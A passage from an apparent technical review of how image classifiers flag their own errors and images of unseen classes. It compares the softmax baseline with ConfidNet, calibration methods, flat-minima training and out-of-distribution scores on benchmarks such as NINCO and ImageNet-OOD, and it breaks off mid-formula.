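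A likely reason for the uneven results is that ConfidNet learns what errors look like from the classifier's mistakes on its own training images, and an accurate network makes few of those. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that such methods may fail when a classifier gets nearly all its training images right. They also reproduce figures from the original ConfidNet paper, where ConfidNet beat MSP on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC(correct, wrong) of 87.2% against 85.9%. In FD-Shifts, however, ConfidNet's AURC on the same dataset was slightly worse than MSP's.

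Averaging the softmax came closest to a general improvement, and with the CNN it beat plain MSP on all six ordinary test sets. With the ViT, it did badly under some shifts, raising the AURC from 71 to 145 on the new iWildCam sub-groups and from 63 to 304 on the shifted tissue images. AURC also depends on accuracy, so some of this increase may come from less accurate predictions rather than worse ranking. The claim that the softmax baseline is best or nearly best on known classes holds only for the better of its plain and averaged versions, and a team does not know in advance which is better.

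The 50 runs also allow finer measures of uncertainty. Researchers often link the average entropy of the runs, which is high when each run is unsure, to ambiguous images, and mutual information, which is high when the runs disagree, to unfamiliar ones. Mutual information should therefore do better on new classes, but with the CNN it did worse on the held-out iWildCam species, with an AURC of 218 against 175 for average entropy. Jaeger and colleagues found no consistent sign that the two measures pick up different kinds of uncertainty, and found neither generally better than the averaged MSP.

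The choice of network often mattered more than the choice of score. Replacing the CNN with the ViT reduced the AURC of MSP on CIFAR-100 from 70.2 to 14.2, mostly because the ViT made fewer mistakes. On iWildCam, the ViT did worse, with an AURC of 86.1 against the CNN's 62.3. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet images the ViT had learned from were too different from wildlife-camera photographs.

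### Rounding errors in the softmax

Rounding can also easily weaken the baseline. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. With the usual 32 bits per number, this happens once the top logit leads the others by about 17. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image with a lead of 18 and correctly labels another with a lead of 25. Their true softmax probabilities are about 0.999999985 and 0.99999999999. In 32-bit arithmetic both become 1, so MSP can't rank the mistake below the correct answer.

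Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and MSP's results became much worse. They then found that the standard 32 bits also caused errors, mainly with the ViT, whose predictions were more confident. The table gives AUROC(correct, wrong) for MSP on ordinary test images.

| Classifier | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
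| ViT, BREEDS | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 79.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The rounding error is large enough to reverse a comparison. On BREEDS with the ViT, max-logit has an AURC of 3.49. MSP does clearly worse in 32-bit arithmetic (4.56) and clearly better in 64-bit (1.89). Max-logit skips the softmax, so this rounding doesn't affect it. Any paper that reports a gain over MSP on a highly confident network should therefore state how it computed the softmax.

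Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, as they did for their own results. Dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1 also reduces the rounding, because it shrinks the gaps between them.

### New-class detectors on ordinary errors

Zhu and colleagues tested several of the scores that FD-Shifts left out, as well as two methods that change the training, outlier exposure and LogitNorm (which scales the logits to a fixed length). They trained three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured how well each method separated correct from wrong answers on the ordinary test images. The other methods in the table are post-hoc. The figures are AUROC(correct, wrong) on CIFAR-100.

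| Method | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 84.9% | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 83.8% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| LogitNorm | 79.6% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| Max-logit | 77.7% | 85.6% | 79.1% |
| Energy | 76.8% | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| ReAct | 74.9% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| ODIN | 69.0% | 81.0% | 75.7% |

All six methods were worse than MSP at detecting mistakes on ordinary images with all three networks, and the same was true on CIFAR-10. MSP did better in all 36 comparisons, which is stronger evidence against the other methods than a worse average would be. Outlier exposure came close on CIFAR-10, trailing by 0.05 points with WideResNet. The paper reports a similar pattern for two ResNets trained on ImageNet.

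Zhu and colleagues explain the result with two classes that differ in one feature. Suppose the classes are equally common and the feature has a normal distribution in each, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −2 and +2. An image at 0 is midway between the classes, so the classifier is right half the time and a well-trained network has an MSP of 0.5. An image at 4 almost certainly belongs to the second class and has an MSP of nearly 1. Yet images at 0 are twice as common as images at 4, because both classes produce them. A score that measures how common an image is would therefore flag the image at 4 first, even though the classifier is far more likely to be wrong about the one at 0.

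In the same example, MSP misses an image at 8. This image is extremely rare in both classes and probably shows something new, but it is so much closer to the second class that its MSP is also nearly 1. A score based on rarity would flag it, whereas MSP detects new images only when they fall between known classes.

### Does calibration help or harm?

In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked whether methods that improve calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) also help MSP find errors. Most of the methods they tried change how the network is trained. Label smoothing, for instance, trains the network to give the true class a probability somewhat below 1, such as 0.91 with ten classes. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels.

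Mixup and label smoothing both made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC(correct, wrong) fell from 90.8% to 86.9% with mixup and to 81.9% with label smoothing. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well, left it almost unchanged at 90.7%. But mixup improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

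These methods do harm because they lower the network's confidence in nearly all its answers, including correct ones for which high confidence was justified. This shrinks the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it also makes the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap more.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, 41% of the errors got through with mixup and 45% with ordinary training. Label smoothing was also level with ordinary training. These differences are within the variation between runs and show no sign of harm at that threshold. The damage must be higher in the confidence ranking, among the answers a system would keep if it answered only when very sure. A team that plans to answer almost every image has less reason to avoid these methods than the AUROC figures suggest.

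Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) object in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* that the right kind of calibration does help. They start from temperature scaling, which divides every logit of a trained classifier by the same number $T$. This can change the order of MSP scores only when there are more than two classes. For example, images with logits (5, 3, −10) and (5, 2, 2) have MSPs of 0.88 and 0.91. Dividing all the logits by 2 gives 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses the order, because a higher temperature lowers the MSP more when the remaining probability is spread over several classes.

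Ao and colleagues give each class $c$ its own temperature:

$$T_c = T\,(1 + \gamma\, m_c)$$

Here $m_c$ is the rescaled average of confidence minus accuracy for class $c$, and the developer tunes the constant $\gamma$. Suppose a classifier is equally confident about huskies and teapots but is right on only 60% of the huskies and 95% of the teapots. A positive $\gamma$ gives huskies the higher temperature, which shrinks the "husky" logit and moves doubtful "husky" answers down the ranking relative to "teapot" answers. Plain MSP does not use this per-class information.

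One study took a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, removed the least certain predictions in steps, and measured accuracy on the rest. Only temperature scaling and the study's own class-wise version of it did better than the uncalibrated network as more images were removed. Label smoothing had the highest accuracy on the full test set but fell behind once 5% of the images were removed.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that label smoothing makes errors harder to find. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling had little effect. In their later paper, tuning the temperature on separate validation images lowered the AUROC for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 89.2%, and tuning it on the test set itself raised the AUROC only to 90.9%. It is still unclear whether class-wise temperatures give a worthwhile gain. Ao and colleagues support their claim with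 curves but don't give a summary figure for the size of the gain, and they rank images by the entropy of the softmax instead of MSP. They also test only on ordinary images, so their results do not show whether temperatures fitted before a shift still help after it.

### Better training with the same score

Zhu and colleagues propose keeping MSP but training the network to reach a "flat minimum", a solution where small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They expected this to help because an answer that stays the same when the weights change should have a wide margin over the other classes. Correct answers would then keep a high MSP, while fragile, mistaken ones would get a lower one.

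They combine two existing techniques. At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, then updates the network as if that change had been made. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from many points late in training. The table shows the effect on MSP with ResNet110.

| Test | Ordinary training | Flat minima |
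|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct against wrong | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100, correct against wrong | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, correct against wrong | 79.9% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, correct against wrong | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, known against new classes | 89.9% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100, known against new classes | 74.2% | 72.9% |

Unlike ConfidNet's gains, the improvement in error detection held on corrupted images, and it was larger there than on ordinary ones. It also appeared with the other two networks. On Tiny-ImageNet the improvement was smaller, at 1.5 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.4 for a ResNet-18.

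The method also made the classifiers more accurate. ResNet110, for example, rose from 73.3% to 75.6% on CIFAR-100. AUGRC fell from 0.065 to 0.053, and its formula shows that roughly 60% of that drop comes from making fewer errors and the rest from ranking errors lower. Users benefit from both, but only the better ranking is progress in detecting errors.

For new classes, the results were mixed. On CIFAR-100 with MSP, training for flat minima raised AUROC from 78.0% to 81.5% for WideResNet but lowered it for ResNet110 and for DenseNet, where it fell from 76.8% to 71.3%. Using energy instead of MSP on the same retrained networks gave AUROCs between 80% and 88%. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well that combination finds ordinary errors, and their results for energy give little reason to expect it to match MSP.

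Their experiments also show that the baseline's strength depends on when training stops. Late in ordinary training, accuracy kept rising while AUROC(correct, wrong) fell. Stopping earlier would have kept AUROC higher, but the classifier would have made more mistakes. With flat-minima training, both kept improving until the end. Two papers can therefore report different results for "the softmax baseline" on the same dataset, and a new score that beats a carelessly trained baseline may lose to a well-trained one.

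Other training methods have also beaten ordinary training while keeping MSP as the score. One of them, CRL, trains the network to be more confident on training images that it has classified correctly more often so far. It raised AUROC(correct, wrong) on CIFAR-100 from 84.9% to 86.6% with ResNet110. When some classes had far fewer training images than others, CRL often made the results worse, whereas flat minima still improved them.

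### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

FD-Shifts dates from 2022, and researchers have since proposed many new scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a much larger set of scores, including NNGuide (which uses nearest neighbours), fDBD (which uses distances to the boundaries between classes) and CTM (which compares an image's features with the average features of each class). They used three methods to train CNNs and ViTs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet.

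Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were still the best at separating correct from wrong answers, on both CNNs and ViTs. For detecting new classes, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. On CNNs, scores based on the margins between classes were strongest for near images, while NNGuide, fDBD and CTM became more competitive for farther ones. On ViTs, the best were mainly scores that, like ViM, measure the part of an image's features outside the directions typical of training images.

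The researchers ranked the scores within each test, and a score is "in the lead" if its average rank did not differ significantly from the best. Ranking prevents one dataset with large AURC values from dominating the result, but it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. A stricter correction for the number of comparisons would keep every score already in the leading groups and might add others. The study is therefore good evidence that softmax scores remain among the best error detectors, but weaker evidence that every other score is worse.

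The gap is clearer in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, where MSP beat KNN by more than 20 points at separating correct from wrong answers. Neither study answers the question for vision-language classifiers, which choose a label by comparing an image with written descriptions of the classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use such a model, CLIP, to measure how far new images are from known ones, but they rank scores from conventional classifiers.

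Their work also offers a possible way to predict where another score might help. As a classifier trains, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their average and align with that class's weights, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe each classifier by eight measurements of this pattern and use them to predict a shortlist of competitive scores for near, middling and distant out-of-distribution images. A team can use this method without any out-of-distribution images of its own.

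They fitted the predictor on one CNN design, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. For each test, they measured the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best score overall. On average, this gap was 55% to 80% smaller than for the strongest single score used everywhere. The comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best score, picked after the results were known. A team using the shortlist would have to choose one score, or combine them, without knowing the results.

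Results in medical imaging divide by kind of failure in the same way. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. They also cite OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, where feature-based scores performed best. Before replacing MSP because of the OpenMIBOOD result, a hospital would need to check how many of its classifier's failures come from unfamiliar images and how many are ordinary misdiagnoses.

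## What do recent detectors respond to?

Many scores detect unfamiliar images well in benchmarks, but that doesn't prove they detect new classes. The unfamiliar images usually come from a different source than the known ones, so a score may be responding to differences in lighting, framing or style. Some of the unfamiliar images may not show a new class.

### Known classes in the test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines the image sets that researchers commonly use as new classes for ImageNet-1K classifiers. Objects from the 1,000 known classes appeared in 59.5% of the images in Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those in Species, a collection of living things, but in only 4.9% of those in OpenImage-O, whose makers selected the images by hand. Yang and colleagues point out that Species includes a mushroom class called "Agaric Xanthodermus", although "agaric"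 is already an ImageNet-1K class.

Contamination limits the AUROC that any detector can reach. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly new image below every known one and scores the contaminated images like ordinary known ones. On Places, the 40.5% of images that are truly new contribute an AUROC of 100% and the rest contribute 50%, so the detector's overall AUROC is 70%. On OpenImage-O, it is 98%. A ten-point improvement on truly new images would raise the overall AUROC on Places by only four points.

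Contamination can also change which detector looks best. A more accurate classifier is more likely to confidently recognise the known object in a contaminated image, and the benchmark counts that confidence as a mistake. A score that responds to style may get credit for flagging the same image merely because the image comes from another source. In failure detection, a researcher who treats every image in Species as an error will count some correct "agaric" answers as failures.

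Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and checked each image for known objects. Few scores consistently beat MSP on NINCO. But researchers still use the older sets. For example, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests a new method on eight sets, including Places and Species.

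### New classes from the same source

NINCO excludes the known classes, but its images come from outside ImageNet and may still look different from the classifier's training images. Yang and colleagues tried to remove that difference too by taking the images for their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet's creators gathered images for all these classes in the same way, so images of known and new classes should differ in little besides what they show.

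Most of the work was choosing the classes. ImageNet-21K arranges them in WordNet, a tree in which general terms branch into more specific ones. The researchers removed the known classes and everything above or below them in the tree. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because its images can show ice cream, a known class. They also removed everything under "organism", where the tree is unreliable. For example, "herbivore" contains photographs of cattle, but WordNet places it neither above nor below "cattle".

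These steps left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each one with all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so the researchers kept only sister classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The sisters of "microwave" include "oven" and "coffee maker", since all three are kitchen appliances. This left 2,874 classes and 13,831 pairs to compare. They looked at example images for the pairs and picked 1,000 classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones. A viola would not qualify, since it looks just like a violin unless the two are side by side.

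They then dropped classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as an unfamiliar variety of a known category, like the cat in their example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images that most resembled ImageNet-1K images. They rejected "aqualung" because nearly every image of one shows a scuba diver, and "scuba diver" is a known class. The manual selection took 20 hours and the last review another six. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and skyscrapers.

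### New class or new style?

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to compare semantic and covariate shift at the same distance from the training data. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances and calculated how well scores from an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier separated each group from ImageNet-1K.

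Energy, ViM and ReAct all separated ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-OOD at similar distances. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results for each dataset:

$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the part of the AUROC that distance does not explain. For energy, its 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals also did not overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. Energy therefore tends to flag a painting of a dog more readily than a photograph of a new object that is equally far from the training images.

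The size of the gap is uncertain. $\alpha$ describes only images at distance zero, and the gap at other distances also depends on the slopes of the two lines. The distances also come from one network's features, and another network's features might place a painting farther from a photograph. But a much simpler test supports the same conclusion. The researchers zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence near 100%. The label stayed correct, and the MSP fell only to 98%. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that scored lower than the ostrich.

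| Score | Before zooming | After zooming |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | over 99% | 61.4% |

At a threshold that flags 75% of new-class images, MSP and energy would keep the zoomed ostrich, while ViM and ReAct would flag it. One photograph can't show how often this happens. But the zoom changed neither the true class nor the classifier's answer, so only the framing can explain the drop.

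Yang and colleagues also applied seven common scores to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The networks had not been trained on any images, so no images were in-distribution for them, and the researchers expected an AUROC of about 50% on any dataset. The AUROCs were near 50% on ImageNet-OOD but above 50% on severely blurred ImageNet images, which means that the scores tended to flag blurred images as out-of-distribution. They were below 50% on severely noisy images and mostly below 50% on ImageNet-R. Untrained Wide ResNets gave similar results, as did untrained DenseNets for every score except ViM.

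The result shows that a score can respond to an image's appearance even when the network is untrained. It doesn't explain how the scores behave with trained networks, because training can change the direction of the response. The scores tended to accept ImageNet-R when the network was untrained, but they flag much of it when the network has learned ImageNet. It is also reasonable to expect an AUROC of 50% from an untrained network only if a detector should rely on what the classifier has learned. A detector for covariate shift would be correct to flag a difference in blur between two sets of images.

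### Nine scores on 13 networks

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC when the known images are ordinary ImageNet test images.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, OpenImage-O | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 90.0% | 86.9% |
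| Max-logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| Max-cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 88.7% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 88.3% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 68.7% | 55.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP at new-class detection by 5.5 points, while ViM beat it by 4.3 and max-logit by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B did slightly worse than MSP, ViM matched it and max-logit beat it by only 0.7 points. The paper's caption lists 0.7 as the best improvement, but max-cosine improved on MSP by 0.9, which is still less than a third of max-logit's gain on OpenImage-O.

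To find out why the gains had disappeared, the researchers looked at the images on which each score differed most from MSP. ViM tended to flag images that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more such images than ImageNet-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) similarly argues that far-OOD datasets in general are easier to detect because they combine new classes with a large covariate shift.

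A score like ASH-B, whose gain depends on appearance, may still help a team find new objects if those objects always have a different visual style. But a fixed forest camera photographs a deer from a new class against the same trees and in the same light as one from a known class, so a gain on OpenImage-O is a poor guide to how well a score would find the new deer.

Other kinds of detector showed the same pattern on a single ResNet-50. On OpenImage-O, MSP had a new-class AUROC of 84.0%, while ODIN, run without its usual small changes to the image, and OpenMax, a method from open-set recognition, both reached 87.4%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet-OOD, where MSP had 79.2%, ODIN 80.4% and OpenMax 80.2%. MSP detected failures better than either method on both datasets.

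Replacing the ordinary known images with shifted ones made new-class detection much worse. When the known images were sketches and the new ones were photographs from ImageNet-OOD, all nine scores did worse than chance. MSP got 46.4%, max-logit 41.0% and KNN 26.3%, which means that KNN gave the sketch a lower score than the photograph in about three out of four pairs. MSP was the best score on sketches, on ImageNet-R (48.0%) and on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C (55.5%), but its results were still close to chance.

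Researchers still disagree about whether such sensitivity to style is a fault. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method for detecting both kinds of shift and treats ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R images as ones to flag. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a full-spectrum test, in which a detector should accept shifted images like these. ASH-S, another variant of ASH, did best on that test among the methods that edit activations. A score that reacts strongly to style would do better in the first evaluation than in the second, even though its ability to recognise new classes is the same.

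### Where max-logit's gain comes from

Max-logit was better than MSP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures. To explain this, Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores rank each group of images. Images from new classes had almost the same ranks under both. Correctly classified images ranked slightly higher under MSP. The clearest difference was that misclassified images ranked higher under max-logit.

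Max-logit's advantage at new-class detection therefore came from keeping more of the classifier's mistakes. The pairwise AUROCs confirm this.

| Score | AUROC(correct, new) | AUROC(wrong, new) | AUROC(correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Max-logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

If the classifier is 76% accurate, as the standard ResNet-50 is, max-logit's new-class AUROC is 1.2 points higher than MSP's. Max-logit gains 1.7 points by ranking misclassified images above new-class images more often, and loses 0.5 points by separating correctly classified images from new-class images less well. Its AUROC(correct, wrong) is almost nine points lower than MSP's.

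With a figure of 54.7%, MSP barely separates misclassified images from images of new classes, which is a serious weakness only if the goal is to detect new classes.

### How far do the results extend?

Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and vision transformers can behave differently. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that feature-based scores did beat MSP on transformers pretrained on a larger dataset before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

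Li, Lu and colleagues later used ImageNet-OOD to test 14 networks, including transformers, and reported the share of new images that pass (FPR95). The table compares MSP and max-logit on four of these networks. They include ConvNeXt V2-L, a recent convolutional design, and ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer first trained without labels on 142 million images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, max-logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, max-logit |
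|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

For the first three networks, max-logit accepted fewer texture images than MSP but slightly more ImageNet-OOD images. This agrees with the earlier finding that gains on visually distinct images shrink or disappear on ImageNet-OOD. But for the largest network, max-logit beat MSP on ImageNet-OOD by 11 points, though it still accepted 45% of the new images. The finding that newer scores hardly help on ImageNet-OOD may therefore not hold for very large pretrained networks.

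A second limitation is that ImageNet-OOD's new classes include no animals. The paper describes removing all organisms, but the published list still includes people, such as "nurse" and "astronaut", and plants, such as "prickly pear". ImageNet-1K has many animal classes that look alike, so the dataset leaves out one of the hardest and most practical cases, a new species that resembles a known one. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well any score would work in a wildlife project.

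The researchers also used the settings that each score's inventors had chosen in their own ImageNet experiments, without tuning them for the 13 networks. This probably explains ReAct's poor result. If the ceiling is high enough, ReAct clips nothing and leaves the energy score unchanged, yet it scored 16.5 points below energy on ImageNet-OOD. A loss that large suggests that the ceiling was too low for some of the networks. The experiment is a fair test of ReAct with its original settings, but weak evidence about a well-tuned version. Max-logit, energy and max-cosine have no such settings, so the lack of tuning does not affect their results.

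Newer scores have also used ImageNet-OOD as a test set. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, include it with NINCO in their tests of a score called LogitGap, mostly on CLIP. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, the score is the average gap between the first and the others:

$$s_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}(z_1 - z_j)$$

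A refined version uses only the largest few logits, because the rest add noise. Liang and colleagues report that LogitGap consistently outperforms earlier scores at detecting new classes. They also prove that it lets through no more new-class images than MSP does if MSP's softmax divides the logits by a temperature above $2(K-1)$. For 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, so the proof does not cover MSP as people normally use it.

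LogitGap also shares a weakness with energy in failure detection. For the husky, malamute and teapot classifier, the near tie (10, 9.5, 0) has gaps of 0.5 and 10, which average to a score of 5.25. The much clearer decision (5, 0, 0) scores 5. LogitGap would therefore flag the clear decision first, although the near tie is more likely to be wrong.

### Can a classifier's features reveal new classes?

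Li, Lu and colleagues doubt that any of these scores can find new classes reliably, because they all start from a classifier that learned only to tell known classes apart. They trained a small network, a ResNet-18, on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it classified those three correctly 95% of the time. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two animals apart. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

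Most classifiers have far more than three classes, and a network that must separate 1,000 learns many more features. To test how well those features distinguish known classes from new ones, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from images of known and new classes, and tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no labelled examples of the new classes, so the oracle should outperform any real detector that uses the same features.

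On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the two groups completely. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through feature space and a curved one might separate more of the images. The oracle also uses only the features just before the final layer. Earlier layers may hold information that these features lack, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* examines whether a detector benefits from using those layers.

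The oracle also showed that much of the error came from useful information the detector failed to pick out, a second problem that may be more important in practice. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to known and new features together and tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions. With the best choice, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

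A developer could not choose the best directions without examples of the new classes, and the best directions depended on which new classes the researchers used. In the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Methods that try to find the useful directions using only images of the known classes, such as ViM, improved little on plain Mahalanobis distance with the transformers and sometimes did worse.

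Scores based on logits can also mistake known classes for new ones when the classifier is unsure. Some ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several known classes, so the classifier is unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, scores based on logits had an AUROC of only about 60%. These scores can also mistake unfamiliar images for known classes. They did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, where the classifiers were often as confident as on known classes.

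A classifier can still help find new classes despite these failures. MSP's AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD is well above chance, and the oracle's results suggest that the features contain more information than current scores extract. But the dog test shows that detection can fail almost completely when the known classes are few and badly chosen for detecting new ones. A developer can't tell from images of the known classes alone how close a classifier is to failing this way.

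### Outliers, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues also examined several common remedies. The simplest combines features with logits. They added the Mahalanobis score to MSP after putting both on the same scale. The sum helped on Textures with some networks but had no clear advantage over either score alone on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM's results were similarly inconsistent.

Outlier exposure gives the network some of the missing information by also training it on outlier images from a different dataset. When a ResNet-18 was trained this way on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most of the new-class test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But the classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by more than ten points. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images seems to make it worse at recognising familiar objects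 in them, which leaves more mistakes for a failure detector to catch.

Adding an "other" class has a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "other" class, but it did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This approach can work when a developer knows roughly what images the network will receive, but it offers little protection against unexpected ones.

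Ensemble methods train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures how much the networks still have to learn about the known classes. With unlimited training data, every network would reach the same solution and the disagreement would disappear, even though new classes would still exist.

Their experiment only partly supports the argument. They fixed the features of a ResNet-18, trained a final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how uncertain that layer's weights were. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network. In a full ensemble, the networks also learn their own features, so their predictions on new images might keep differing for longer. The experiment also shows only that an ensemble's advantage over a single network shrinks, not that the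 ensemble does worse.

A more direct approach is to drop the classifier and train a model to estimate how common each image is among the known ones. Li and colleagues show how this can fail, using single numbers in place of images. The known examples are normally distributed around 0 and the new ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the known examples perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be new. Ranking examples by that model gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be new gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the new examples lie. In a test on real images, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures.

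Larger networks and more varied training data helped. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, and the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was among the best. But its oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary scores did clearly worse than the oracle. Across 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, a network's pretraining data mattered more.

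The best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the images in ImageNet-OOD. The classes were therefore new to the final classifier but not to the network beneath it. Because of this overlap, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, ImageNet-OOD can't be used to test how such a network would handle an object it has never seen. Earlier exposure to many other appliances is an advantage for a company that wants to find kitchen appliances missing from its own list. Ecologists looking for an undescribed species can't count on such exposure, because no earlier collection is likely to have included the animal.

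## Can one rule reject both errors and new classes?

Ecologists who publish animal counts have to discard both misclassified images, such as a deer labelled "elk", and images of species the classifier has no class for. Xia and Bouganis call this problem selective classification with out-of-distribution data (SCOD). Two later papers derived the best possible rule, which needs two separate pieces of information about each image.

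### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the incoming images comes from new classes and the rest from known ones. The system accepts or rejects each image, and it incurs a loss when it accepts a wrong answer ($C_{\text{wrong}}$), accepts a new-class image ($C_{\text{new}}$) or rejects a correct answer ($C_{\text{reject}}$). The best rule rejects an image whenever accepting it has a higher expected loss than rejecting it.

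Let $p_{\text{known}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the densities of images like $x$ among known and new classes, meaning how common such images are in each group. As before, $q(x)$ is the probability that the classifier labels a known-class image like $x$ correctly. The rule then rejects $x$ if

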